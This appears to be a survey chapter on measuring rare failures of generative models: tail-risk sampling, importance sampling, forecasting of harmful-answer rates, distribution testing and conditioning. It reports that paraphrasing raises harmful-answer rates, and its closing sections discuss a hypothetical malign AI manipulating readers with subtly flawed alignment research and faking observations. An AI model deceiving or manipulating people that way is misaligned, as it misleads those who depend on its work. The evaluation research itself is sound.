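After 10,000 samples with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003. A model that fails at that rate would produce 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses would require 300 million samples with no failures, three times the number of uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output once in a million queries. It produces one harmful output a day on average, and has about a 63% chance of producing at least one on any given day.

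If some of the samples fail, the relative accuracy of the estimated failure rate depends mainly on the number of failures. With k failures, the standard error is roughly 1/√k of the estimate. Ten failures in 10,000 samples give an estimated rate of 0.001 and a 95% interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018.

The 3/n rule holds for any network and any number of possible outputs. But it assumes that the test samples come from the same distribution as the outputs in use, and this includes the inputs. Suppose that 1% of real prompts are of a kind that the test left out, and that the model fails on half of them. The failure rate in use is then at least 0.5%, about 17 times the bound from 10,000 clean samples. (Finding out which outputs a user could reach by choosing the inputs is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

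An average over many prompts can also hide large differences between them. Angell and colleagues gave five open chat models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as one for help with a deceptive email to obtain banking details, without using any jailbreak. For each request, they generated one answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. They used a fine-tuned classifier to label which answers were harmful.

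| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

How models rank can change with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 samples per request.

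The judge's errors matter more as the number of samples grows. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that the model always handles safely. Some of the increase in the last column may come from such errors. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that language-model judges are fallible.

### Precision and recall

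Counting the samples that have a property requires a program that checks for it, and no such program exists for many properties of images. Evaluators can instead compare a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones.

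To estimate these regions, an evaluator uses a pretrained network to turn every image into a feature vector. The evaluator then draws a ball around each real image's vector, with a radius equal to the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the real images. Precision is the fraction of generated images whose vectors fall inside at least one ball. Recall is calculated the same way, with the real and generated images swapped.

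The 99% noise mixture from the previous section would have a precision of about 0.01. A GAN that generates flawless pictures of only three dog breeds would have high precision and low recall. Precision and recall therefore resemble validity and breadth in the language-generation theorems, but they are measured relative to a finite set of examples.

Precision and recall are a poor substitute for a specification. Both compare outputs with real images, so any faults in those images become part of the standard. The lookup table of training images from the previous section would score well on both. A fault that affects one output in a thousand can lower precision by at most 0.001, and changing k, the feature network or the batch size can easily have a larger effect.

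### Testing a whole distribution

A tester may also want to know whether the model's entire distribution P matches a reference distribution Q. The usual measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

d(P, Q) = ½ × (sum over all outputs y of |P(y) − Q(y)|)

This distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of outputs. If it is at most 0.01, the probability of satisfying any specification differs by at most 0.01 between P and Q, even if the specification has not been written yet.

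This stronger result takes far more samples. If there are N possible outputs, deciding whether P and Q are equal or at least ε apart takes on the order of √N/ε² plain samples in the worst case. To see where the square root comes from, let Q be uniform over all N outputs and let P be uniform over a random half of them. Any one sample from P looks like a sample from Q. P and Q differ only in how often samples repeat, since two samples coincide with probability 2/N under P and 1/N under Q. Because s samples contain about s²/2 pairs, repeats become likely only when s is close to √N.

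For outputs of 100 bits, N is 2¹⁰⁰, so the test needs on the order of √N = 2⁵⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁵, before including the factor for accuracy. For ten-token texts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, √N is about 3 × 10²³.

The number of samples needed falls sharply if the tester can request conditional samples. In the model that Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2015) and Chakraborty and colleagues (2016) introduced, the tester names a set S of outputs and receives a sample from P restricted to S. In the example above, the tester could draw one output x from P, pick another output y at random from all N, and request ten samples from P restricted to {x, y}. If P is uniform over all N outputs, the chance of getting x all ten times is about one in a thousand. If P covers only half of the outputs, y is missing from P about half the time, and then every sample is x. A few repetitions are enough to tell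 the two cases apart, and the number of repetitions needed does not depend on N.

Whether samples can be restricted to a chosen set of outputs depends on the program under test. Barbarik, which Chakraborty and Meel published in 2019, tests programs that draw random solutions to logical formulas. It can restrict the solutions by adding clauses to the formula, but this is informative only if the program treats the altered formula as a restricted version of the original. Later testing methods fix some of the output's coordinates or restrict the output to an interval.

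In *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) study sampling from chosen intervals of whole numbers. They report that the best earlier method for estimating the distance between an unknown distribution and a known one over N values needs about (log N)² such samples, ignoring smaller factors and the accuracy required. For N = 2¹⁰⁰, (log N)² is 10,000 using base-2 logarithms, while √N is 2⁵⁰.

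Their own testers estimate the probability of a value x by counting the steps needed to narrow an interval down to x. The algorithm starts with a wide interval centred on x, draws a sample from P restricted to that interval, and shrinks the interval so that its edge lies at the sample. It repeats this until only x is left. The number of steps follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is minus the logarithm of the probability of x, so if x has probability e⁻¹⁰, a run takes about ten steps. The procedure needs a continuous distribution, which the testers create by spreading each whole number's probability over a small triangle.

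The number of samples these testers need depends on how smooth the distributions are and not on N, so they also work for distributions with infinitely many possible values. Testing against a Poisson distribution with mean λ takes about (log λ)² interval samples, again ignoring smaller factors. The number of samples also grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the distance that should pass and the distance that should fail, so halving the gap takes about 16 times as many samples. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 1,000 times over earlier testers on the kind of program that standard software libraries use to draw binomial, Poisson and geometric numbers.

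The total variation distance between two distributions, P and Q, is simpler to estimate when the probabilities of both can be computed. It equals the average of max(0, 1 − Q(y)/P(y)) over outputs y drawn from P. Each term is between 0 and 1, so 10,000 ordinary samples give the distance with a standard error of at most 0.005, however many outputs are possible. A developer could use this to compare a language model with a compressed copy of it. Estimating the distance is harder when a program provides only samples, as with a GAN or a commercial service that does not reveal its probabilities.

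For that case, *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) requires only that no efficient program can fool the tester, though it lets the program produce samples that depend on one another. The √N bound, by contrast, applies to a tester that no distribution can fool, including distributions that no computer could sample in a reasonable time. Under the paper's requirement, the number of samples drops to a polynomial in the length of the output, but analysing them may take an enormous amount of computation.

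Every efficiently samplable distribution has an efficient tester if and only if one-way functions do not exist. If they do exist, as most cryptographers believe, no distribution with substantial entropy has an efficient tester.

The proof of this negative part uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from true randomness. Suppose a sampler is meant to use 1,000 random bits to produce uniform 1,000-bit outputs, and someone replaces those bits with a 128-bit seed stretched to the same length. The altered sampler can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, so its distance from the original is almost 1, yet no efficient tester can detect the change.

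If the checker for a behavioural specification is an efficient program, replacing true randomness with pseudorandomness can hardly change the satisfaction probability. Otherwise the checker could be used to distinguish the two, which by definition no efficient program can do.

A more basic obstacle to using these tests for behaviour is that they all need a reference distribution Q, which most specifications do not supply. A rule that code must contain no known vulnerability divides programs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it does not set a probability for each acceptable program. Checking such a rule requires only the counting test. A distributional constraint is also much easier to test than a whole distribution. If half of a model's stories must mention a female character, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate the actual share to within about one percentage point with 95% confidence,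 however many stories are possible.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

Counting is impractical when a failure is so rare that the tester cannot afford enough samples to see it. A standard solution is importance sampling. The tester draws from an altered distribution q, in which failures are common, and corrects each result by the ratio of the two probabilities:

failure rate under p = average, over y drawn from q, of ( p(y)/q(y) if y fails, and 0 otherwise )

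Suppose a model fails exactly when its first token is B, which has probability 0.0001. The tester raises the probability of B to 0.5. About half of the draws now fail, and each failure counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the average over all draws is about 0.0001, the correct value. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 3% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 10 million draws for the same accuracy.

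The estimate goes wrong if q gives too little probability to some kinds of failure. Suppose that the model also fails whenever its first token is C, and that C again has probability 0.0001 under the model but only 10⁻⁷ under q. The true failure rate is now 0.0002. Nearly every run of 1,000 draws contains no C and gives an estimate near 0.0001, with a misleadingly small standard error. About one run in 10,000 contains a C, and that single draw adds 1 to the estimate. The method is unbiased only in the sense that its average over all possible runs equals the true rate.

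Underestimates are the main danger. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that cannot be negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at least one twentieth of the estimate. There is no similar upper bound on the failure rate without further knowledge of q.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the harmful answers of the five chat models. To get q, they computed the difference between each model's average internal activations on harmful and on harmless examples, then steered the model by adding a multiple of this difference to its activations as it generated an answer. A judge assessed the answers, and they weighted each harmful one in proportion to its probability under the normal model divided by its probability under the steered model.

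For long answers, this ratio can vary enormously because it is a product over all the tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 2% at each of 300 tokens, always in the same direction, the ratio reaches about 380. To reduce the variation, Angell and colleagues mixed the steered model's token probabilities with the normal model's, or switched to the normal model after the first few tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

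With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability around 10⁻⁴. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in two of the models, and it reduced the number of samples most where the behaviour was rarest. The method requires access to the model's weights.

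Angell and colleagues then asked another language model, Grok-3, for 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to it was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst paraphrase. A low failure rate on one wording is thus weak evidence that the model will respond safely when another user words the same request differently.

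Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and nobody has checked these directly. The comparison used runs of only 10,000 samples and left out requests for which those runs found no harmful answer. Independent sampling confirms the method for the larger probabilities, but the smallest estimates could be far too low for the reason that the example with C illustrates.

### Estimating rare outputs from activations

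*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a benchmark for much smaller probabilities. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a given target token. The models were Transformers with one, two and four layers, and they always output the most probable next token, so all the randomness came from the input. The inputs were drawn from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens, in which each token is independent of the others.

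Wu and Hilton obtained the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The methods they tested could use only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. With that budget, plain sampling has about one chance in 15,000 of seeing a target whose probability is 10⁻⁹, so its estimate is nearly always zero and cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

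Two kinds of importance sampling use the target token's logit, the score a network gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, as a guide. The first uses gradients to find which input tokens tend to raise the logit, then samples those tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs and favours those with a high target logit, so it can exploit combinations of tokens. In tests, the first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

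Importance sampling gives a positive estimate only if the search finds at least one input that produces the target, which is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes the cryptographic hash SHA-256. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, but treating the function's output as random gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, does not require finding an input that produces the target token. The best version records the model's final internal activations on n random inputs and splits each activation vector into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then pairs every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent. With 65,536 inputs, this makes about 4.3 billion artificial activation vectors, and the share that would produce the target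 is the estimate of its probability. A simpler version fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

Importance sampling came out best, followed by the pairing method. The Gaussian was barely better than giving the same well-chosen constant for every token. This ranking depends on how one penalises errors. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability r and an estimate s is

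r/s − ln(r/s) − 1

It is infinite when the estimate s is zero, as importance-sampling estimates often were. To avoid this, they fitted a correction to each method's results, but fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a tester with a new model would not know.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replace this loss with

loss = ∫ from r to s of (t − r) · (t + c)^(−α) dt

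Here c is a tiny positive constant that keeps the loss finite when s is zero, and α sets how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. The formula is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting its actual best estimate. Parulekar and Liu also multiply the loss by r^(α−2), so that the same relative error gives about the same loss for common and rare events. If c is negligible, tenfold errors give the following losses.

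| Estimate | Loss with α = 1.5 | Loss with α = 2 (Itakura–Saito) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |

With α = 1.5 and the c they used, estimating zero for an event of probability 10⁻⁹ gives a loss of about 30.

They also introduce an estimator based on adaptive multilevel splitting, which writes a tiny probability as a product of moderate ones. For example, an event of probability 10⁻⁹ can be reached through about 30 stages that each have probability 1/2.

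The estimator starts with a population of activation vectors and scores each one by subtracting the highest other logit from the target's logit. It sets a threshold within the current range of scores, discards the vectors below it and copies the rest. It then moves the copies at random, rejecting any move that takes the score below the threshold and favouring vectors that resemble the model's ordinary activations. The threshold rises at each stage until the target has the highest logit, and the estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage. Earlier researchers had applied this method, called splitting, to image classifiers by varying the pixels. Parulekar and Liu vary the activations because text is discrete.

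On Wu and Hilton's benchmark with α = 1.5, splitting beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. With α = 2, the pairing method beat splitting. The pairing method tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the loss with α = 2 penalizes overestimates lightly. Parulekar and Liu suggest that an auditor looking for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that tends to overestimate, while a team that has to investigate every alarm may prefer the less biased one.

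Both choices leave large errors on individual tokens. The spread of the estimators' errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or from a factor of about 4 to a factor of more than 1,000. The benchmark's reference values are also uncertain for the lowest probabilities. An event of probability 10⁻⁹ should occur only about four times in 2³² inputs, which gives a relative standard error of about 48%.

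Splitting relies on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of the extreme activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence, and the results are not sound bounds, which require a proof. Neither study tested a model with more than four layers or a failure longer than a single token.

### Rare properties of whole texts

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study complete texts from TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes stories for young children. They gave it one fixed opening about a rhinoceros and had it generate 100 tokens. Among other things, they asked how often the result would be very hard to read, as measured by a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length.

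Dorman and colleagues change the distribution gradually, multiplying the probability of each text by e^(−λφ), where φ is the readability score, and rescaling the result. A negative λ favours difficult texts, more strongly the further it is from zero. To sample from the altered distribution, they cut the current text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that produces the right frequencies in the long run. They collected texts at ten strengths of bias in each direction, added 200,000 ordinary samples, and weighted all the texts to recover the probabilities under the unaltered model.

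For comparison, Dorman and colleagues also drew 4.2 million texts directly, using about as many tokens as the biased sampling. The direct samples rarely or never reached the extreme scores, while the biased samples gave estimates for events that were orders of magnitude rarer. In the error analysis, doubling the length of the runs changed the estimates for some of the rarest scores by nearly their full size, so they think those estimates are probably correct only in order of magnitude.

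Many of the rare texts with extreme readability scores contained a long invented word with one syllable repeated dozens of times. Such text is far outside the training data, but the model gave it a fairly high probability. Detecting repeated tokens during generation takes little computation, so Dorman and colleagues propose using them as an early warning for texts that would fail the more complex readability check.

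The basic method needs only the model's outputs, so an outsider could run it on a commercial model. However, the score it uses must change gradually. A checker that returns only pass or fail cannot guide the random changes until a failure has already appeared, and Dorman and colleagues say that such cases would need a smoother substitute.

### Forecasting from the largest observed probabilities

All of these methods estimate the probability of a failure for a given prompt or a given distribution of inputs. But deployment will bring far more prompts than any test, and the worst of them will probably be worse than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much worse.

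Jones and colleagues start with the probability that each test prompt elicits the bad behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest probability to expect among n prompts. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, −log Q(n) should shrink by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten, for many distributions. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extrapolate to larger n.

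For example, suppose the worst probability is about 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The values of −ln Q are 13.8 and 9.2, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. The next two values are 6.1 and 4.1. The forecast worst probability is therefore about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and 0.017 among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any one prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts requested instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

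The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest values.

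Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because computing it takes only a single pass through the network. They did not count answers that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error of the forecasts was only 0.17 powers of ten, but these prompts elicited the behaviour much more often. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would produce the keyword in more than half of its answers.

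Many small probabilities can also add up. If prompt i elicits the behaviour with probability pᵢ and the model answers each prompt once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a 10⁻⁵ chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this overall risk for up to 500,000 prompts. Their forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

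Importance sampling could supply better inputs for such forecasts because it estimates the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, whatever its wording. Angell and colleagues did this with their 7,725 paraphrased requests. They used 30% of the requests to predict the chance that at least one of a set of new requests would exceed a given probability of harm, and the predictions matched the other 70% well.

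In both studies, the new prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. A forecast based on last month's prompts does not account for users who change their wording until something works. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment with the prompts the model actually receives.

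## Conditioning a model on a specification

Sampling can reveal how often a model meets its specification, but it leaves the outputs as they are. The most direct way to change them is to keep the model's distribution and remove every output that fails. Let c(y) be 1 if an output y meets the specification and 0 if it does not. Conditioning the model p on c produces the posterior:

p(y | c) = p(y) · c(y) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(y) · c(y) over all outputs

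Z is the satisfaction probability, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to one. In the two-token model from the first section, the acceptable outputs are "A ok", with probability 0.009, and "B ok", with probability 0.090, so Z is 0.099. The posterior gives "A ok" a probability of 0.009/0.099 = 1/11 and "B ok" a probability of 10/11. The specification constrains only the second token, but conditioning on it also lowers the share of outputs that begin with A from 90% to about 9%, because those outputs rarely end in "ok".

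### The closest distribution that always complies

Many distributions never violate the specification, including one that produces "B ok" every time. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) singles out the posterior because, among these distributions, it has the smallest KL divergence from the original model.

The proof is short. Let q be any distribution that produces only acceptable outputs. On those outputs, p(y) equals Z · p(y | c), so

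log( q(y) / p(y) ) = log( q(y) / p(y | c) ) − log Z

Averaging both sides over outputs drawn from q gives

KL( q ‖ p ) = KL( q ‖ posterior ) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every q, and the divergence from q to the posterior is zero only when q is the posterior. The smallest possible value of KL(q ‖ p) is therefore −log Z, which is 2.31 nats for the two-token model. Always producing "B ok" gives 2.41 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(p ‖ q), cannot rank these distributions if the original model ever violates the specification, because it is then infinite for all of them.

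Conditioning also preserves the relative probabilities of acceptable outputs. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a model assigns "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa" in place of "South America". If both sentences meet the condition, the ratio is still 100 after conditioning. Any false sentence that meets the condition likewise keeps its probability relative to the true one, so conditioning does not correct the model's mistakes in these ratios.

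Conditioning can make some faults more common. If a fault occurs in one output in 1,000 and every output with the fault satisfies the specification, conditioning multiplies its share by 1/Z. In the two-token model, that would raise it to about one output in 100.

### The cost of rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws outputs from the original model until one satisfies the specification, then returns it. It needs only samples and a checker, so it works for every model family, including GANs. It is also exact, because it returns each acceptable output in proportion to its original probability.

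The average number of draws is 1/Z, or about 10 for the two-token model, though about 4% of requests need more than 30. The smallest possible divergence is −log Z, so the average number of draws is the exponential of that divergence. If it is 10 nats, each accepted output takes about 22,000 draws on average, and if it is 20 nats, about 485 million.

Conditions that seem modest can take many draws to meet. Kim and colleagues required 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small language model, to contain the word "amazing". About 0.23% of the model's texts, or one in 435, did so by chance. In another test, a version of GPT-2 had to end an unhappy story with a very happy sentence, which it did about once in 200 attempts. Training the model towards the posterior first can reduce the number of draws, as a later section explains.

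A low satisfaction probability also makes the checker's errors more serious. Suppose that 0.23% of outputs are acceptable and that a classifier passes all of them, plus 1% of the rest. About 81% of the outputs it passes would then be violations.

### Prompts and general conditions

A prompt is a restricted kind of condition that fixes certain tokens in advance. An autoregressive model can easily be conditioned on a fixed beginning, such as "Mary had a little", but not on a fixed ending, such as "happily ever after" (see the first section).

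Most specifications do not fix any tokens. A requirement that a text never involve violence, or that readers find it cheerful, applies to the whole text and cannot be expressed by fixing particular words in particular positions.

A prompt can describe a requirement, for instance with the heading "A story without violence", and this often works. But conditioning on the heading is different from conditioning on the requirement itself. Suppose a library has 1,000 stories, of which 600 contain no violence. Ten stories carry the heading, and nine of those contain no violence. Conditioning on the absence of violence means picking one of the 600 at random, while conditioning on the heading means picking one of the ten. The heading therefore gives a violent story 10% of the time, and it can produce only nine of the 600 nonviolent stories.

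Kim and colleagues measured this kind of difference by prompting Gemma-2B to include "amazing" and discarding the texts that still lacked it. The prompt greatly increased the share of texts that passed, but the accepted texts were far from the posterior. They were more alike, scoring 0.156 on a measure of shared five-word sequences, compared with 0.032 for samples from the posterior. The word also tended to appear near the beginning, whereas its position in the posterior was fairly even. In the story test, prompting made the mood improve abruptly and too early. Larger models may follow a description more closely, but that alone would not show that their outputs match the posterior.

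Prompt tuning uses gradient descent to find vectors that the network receives in place of the words of an ordinary prompt. These vectors need not correspond to any text, so the method is closer to retraining the model than to conditioning it on fixed tokens.

### Why exact conditioning can be intractable

Rejection sampling is slow when a condition is rare, and for some conditions there is probably no faster method. Suppose a text must begin with the two prime factors of a particular 600-digit number. Multiplying them is enough to check the answer, and a language model gives the right digits some tiny positive probability, so the posterior exists. But sampling from it would mean factoring the number, which no publicly known method can do in a practical amount of time. The task would be easy if the product were not fixed, since one could choose two primes and multiply them.

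Even a condition on length can hide a problem of this kind. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* proves that computing the probability that a text has exactly a given length is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof uses a model that writes m random bits, one for each variable in a formula. If the bits satisfy the formula, the text ends there, and otherwise the model adds one more symbol. Each step is easy to compute, but the probability of the shorter length is

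(number of solutions) / 2ᵐ

Three of the four possible assignments satisfy the formula "v₁ or v₂", so the probability of satisfying it is 3/4. With 200 variables, there are 2²⁰⁰ assignments. A sampler restricted to the shorter length would also produce a solution whenever one exists, and finding solutions to logical formulas is a standard NP-hard problem.

The same question is easy for a Markov model, in which the next token depends only on a fixed number of preceding ones. A program can compute the chance of success once for each short context and reuse it. This shortcut doesn't work for a Transformer, whose next token can depend on everything written so far. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* points out that the condition can also make the problem hard. If all tokens were independent, the network would directly give the probability that a text ends in "love". A condition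 based on a neural classifier could still be hard to handle, because the classifier's output may depend on all the tokens together.

More training would not always help. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, consider texts that consist of a logical formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it. A complete text is easy to check and score. But an autoregressive model must give the probability of the assignment's first bit immediately after the formula. To do this correctly, it must determine whether any satisfying assignment starts with that bit.

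Lin and colleagues prove that no autoregressive model can give positive probability to these texts and no others if its number of parameters and running time grow only polynomially with the length of the text. This holds regardless of how much data and computation are used in training. The result assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. Informally, this means that some problems with easily checked solutions remain hard even for a program with precomputed hints, such as a trained network's weights, if the size of the hints grows only polynomially with the input.

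Kim and colleagues adapt the argument to conditioning. Their original model writes a problem and then a candidate solution, and they condition on the solution being valid. If P ≠ NP, no autoregressive model that computes each step in polynomial time matches the posterior exactly. Training can bring a model closer to the posterior, but no general method can build an arbitrary condition into the weights exactly.

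A model can avoid the limit by giving up either easy scoring or efficient sampling, both of which an autoregressive model has. A latent-variable model can choose a hidden assignment, write a formula that the assignment satisfies, and then leave the assignment out. It can produce every formula that has a solution and no others, which Lin and colleagues show no ordinary autoregressive model of reasonable size can do. But the probability of a given formula is then a sum over all the hidden assignments, which makes it hard to compute. An energy-based model, which gives each text a score without making the scores sum to one, keeps scoring easy but loses efficient sampling.

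Gupta and colleagues' proof for diffusion models hides the output of a one-way function in the data, as the first section described. It encodes each bit by placing a coordinate on one of two sets of evenly spaced points, one shifted from the other by half the spacing. Under heavy noise, both sets look like the same smooth Gaussian, so the network can estimate the score without determining the bit. Under light noise, it can estimate the score by finding the nearest point. Ordinary generation is therefore easy at every noise level, but generating a sample that matches accurate measurements of these coordinates still amounts to inverting the function.

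The result holds even if the measurements contain a little noise and the sampler only has to be approximately correct. Gupta and colleagues show that if some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, rejection sampling is close to the best possible general method. The number of draws it needs grows exponentially with the number of measurements. If a random sample had a one in ten chance of matching each of 20 independent measurements, it would take 10²⁰ draws on average to match them all.

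Like the diffusion result, the other proofs concern the worst case, so fast methods may still exist for many ordinary conditions. *Hidden Biases* notes that language models often narrowly miss a formal requirement, for example by writing eleven or thirteen syllables when asked for a twelve-syllable line. Such near misses are consistent with the theorems, but they could have other causes.

### What a condition implies about the source of a text

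A perfect sampler for the posterior would still produce whatever the original model treats as the most likely way to meet the condition. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, explore the consequences for very capable language models. They treat such a model as a predictor of the world that sees it only through a kind of camera, namely the process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. In these terms, conditioning on a text is an inference about the world behind it:

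P(world | text) ∝ P(text | world) · P(world)

Users can condition a model on what a text contains, but not directly on facts. Hubinger and colleagues prompted a GPT-3.5 model with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction claiming to offer one. The second prompt selected texts that claim to solve the problem, whether or not they do.

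Dates have the same weakness, because a text from today can carry a date from the future. Hubinger and colleagues asked another GPT-3.5 model whether newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 and rejected the same article with a later date. But its answers were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 yet accept the same article dated 2100. They suggest attaching accurate dates and web addresses to all training texts so that users can condition on these labels. The model could still treat a label as a possible error.

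*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argues that conditioning has an advantage because it selects outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they achieve a goal. Conditioning on someone having a lot of paperclips should produce a person who bought them in a shop, not a machine that turns everything into paperclips. But favouring likely explanations can also lead to worlds the user did not intend.

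The main danger that Hubinger and colleagues describe is that the most likely author of a very good text may be another AI system. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game would almost certainly have come from human players, but by 2022 it would have come from a computer. The two-token model shows how quickly such an inference can change. Let A stand for a human author, B for an AI author, and "ok" for an exceptionally good text. In this example, AI systems write only 10% of all texts but 10 of every 11 exceptionally good ones.

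Hubinger and colleagues saw a small sign of this. A GPT-3.5 model wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI writer had written it. When they placed the statement about the author at the beginning, the model named "Sophia" as the author instead. They acknowledge that this model had received extra training on human instructions, which may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

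Predicting text by an AI author becomes dangerous if that AI is both powerful and malign. To manipulate its readers, it might write a convincing but subtly flawed solution to alignment. Even a rough imitation of such a text could do harm, so the model does not have to be as powerful as the AI it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that conditioning would then be safe mainly in worlds that were already safe, because if malign AI systems were likely to arise anyway, predictions of the future would tend to include their work.

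The argument depends on language models being predictors of this kind. Hubinger and colleagues list other possibilities, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics, and they are unsure how well the description fits models trained with human feedback. Their experiments consist of a few outputs from GPT-3.5 models, which illustrate the argument more than they test it.

### Proposed remedies and their limits

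One possible remedy is to add conditions that make powerful AI systems less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, a collapse in AI research or a nuclear war that some safety researchers survive. Hubinger and colleagues object that a malign AI might already exist and be able to fake all of these observations. Suppose the model gives this a probability of one in 1,000, and humans would satisfy the user's conditions only one time in 10,000. The odds are then about ten to one that the text comes from the AI. Each further condition makes the human explanation less probable but barely changes the probability of the AI explanation.

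Predicting only the near future gives people less time to build such an AI, but it also makes a great discovery by humans less likely. Users could divide the research into parts and run many short predictions in parallel. They could not safely feed the results of one run into the next, because years of research appearing overnight would be an improbable observation. The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run independently has a 1% chance of imitating a malign AI, a user should expect about one such text in 100 runs.

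A developer could also train the model only on older texts, from a time when a hidden AI was less plausible. This excludes much of the available data and limits the questions that users can ask. If the developer instead keeps the newer data and conditions on an alternative past, such as one with a nuclear war in 2020, the text may look like fiction or deception because the training data show that no such war happened.

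Another proposal is to remove all AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model never predicts an AI author. The filter would have to be nearly perfect, and nobody knows how to ensure that a model trained on the filtered data learns to predict only human authors. A malign AI could also persuade humans to write what it wanted, and their texts would pass the filter.

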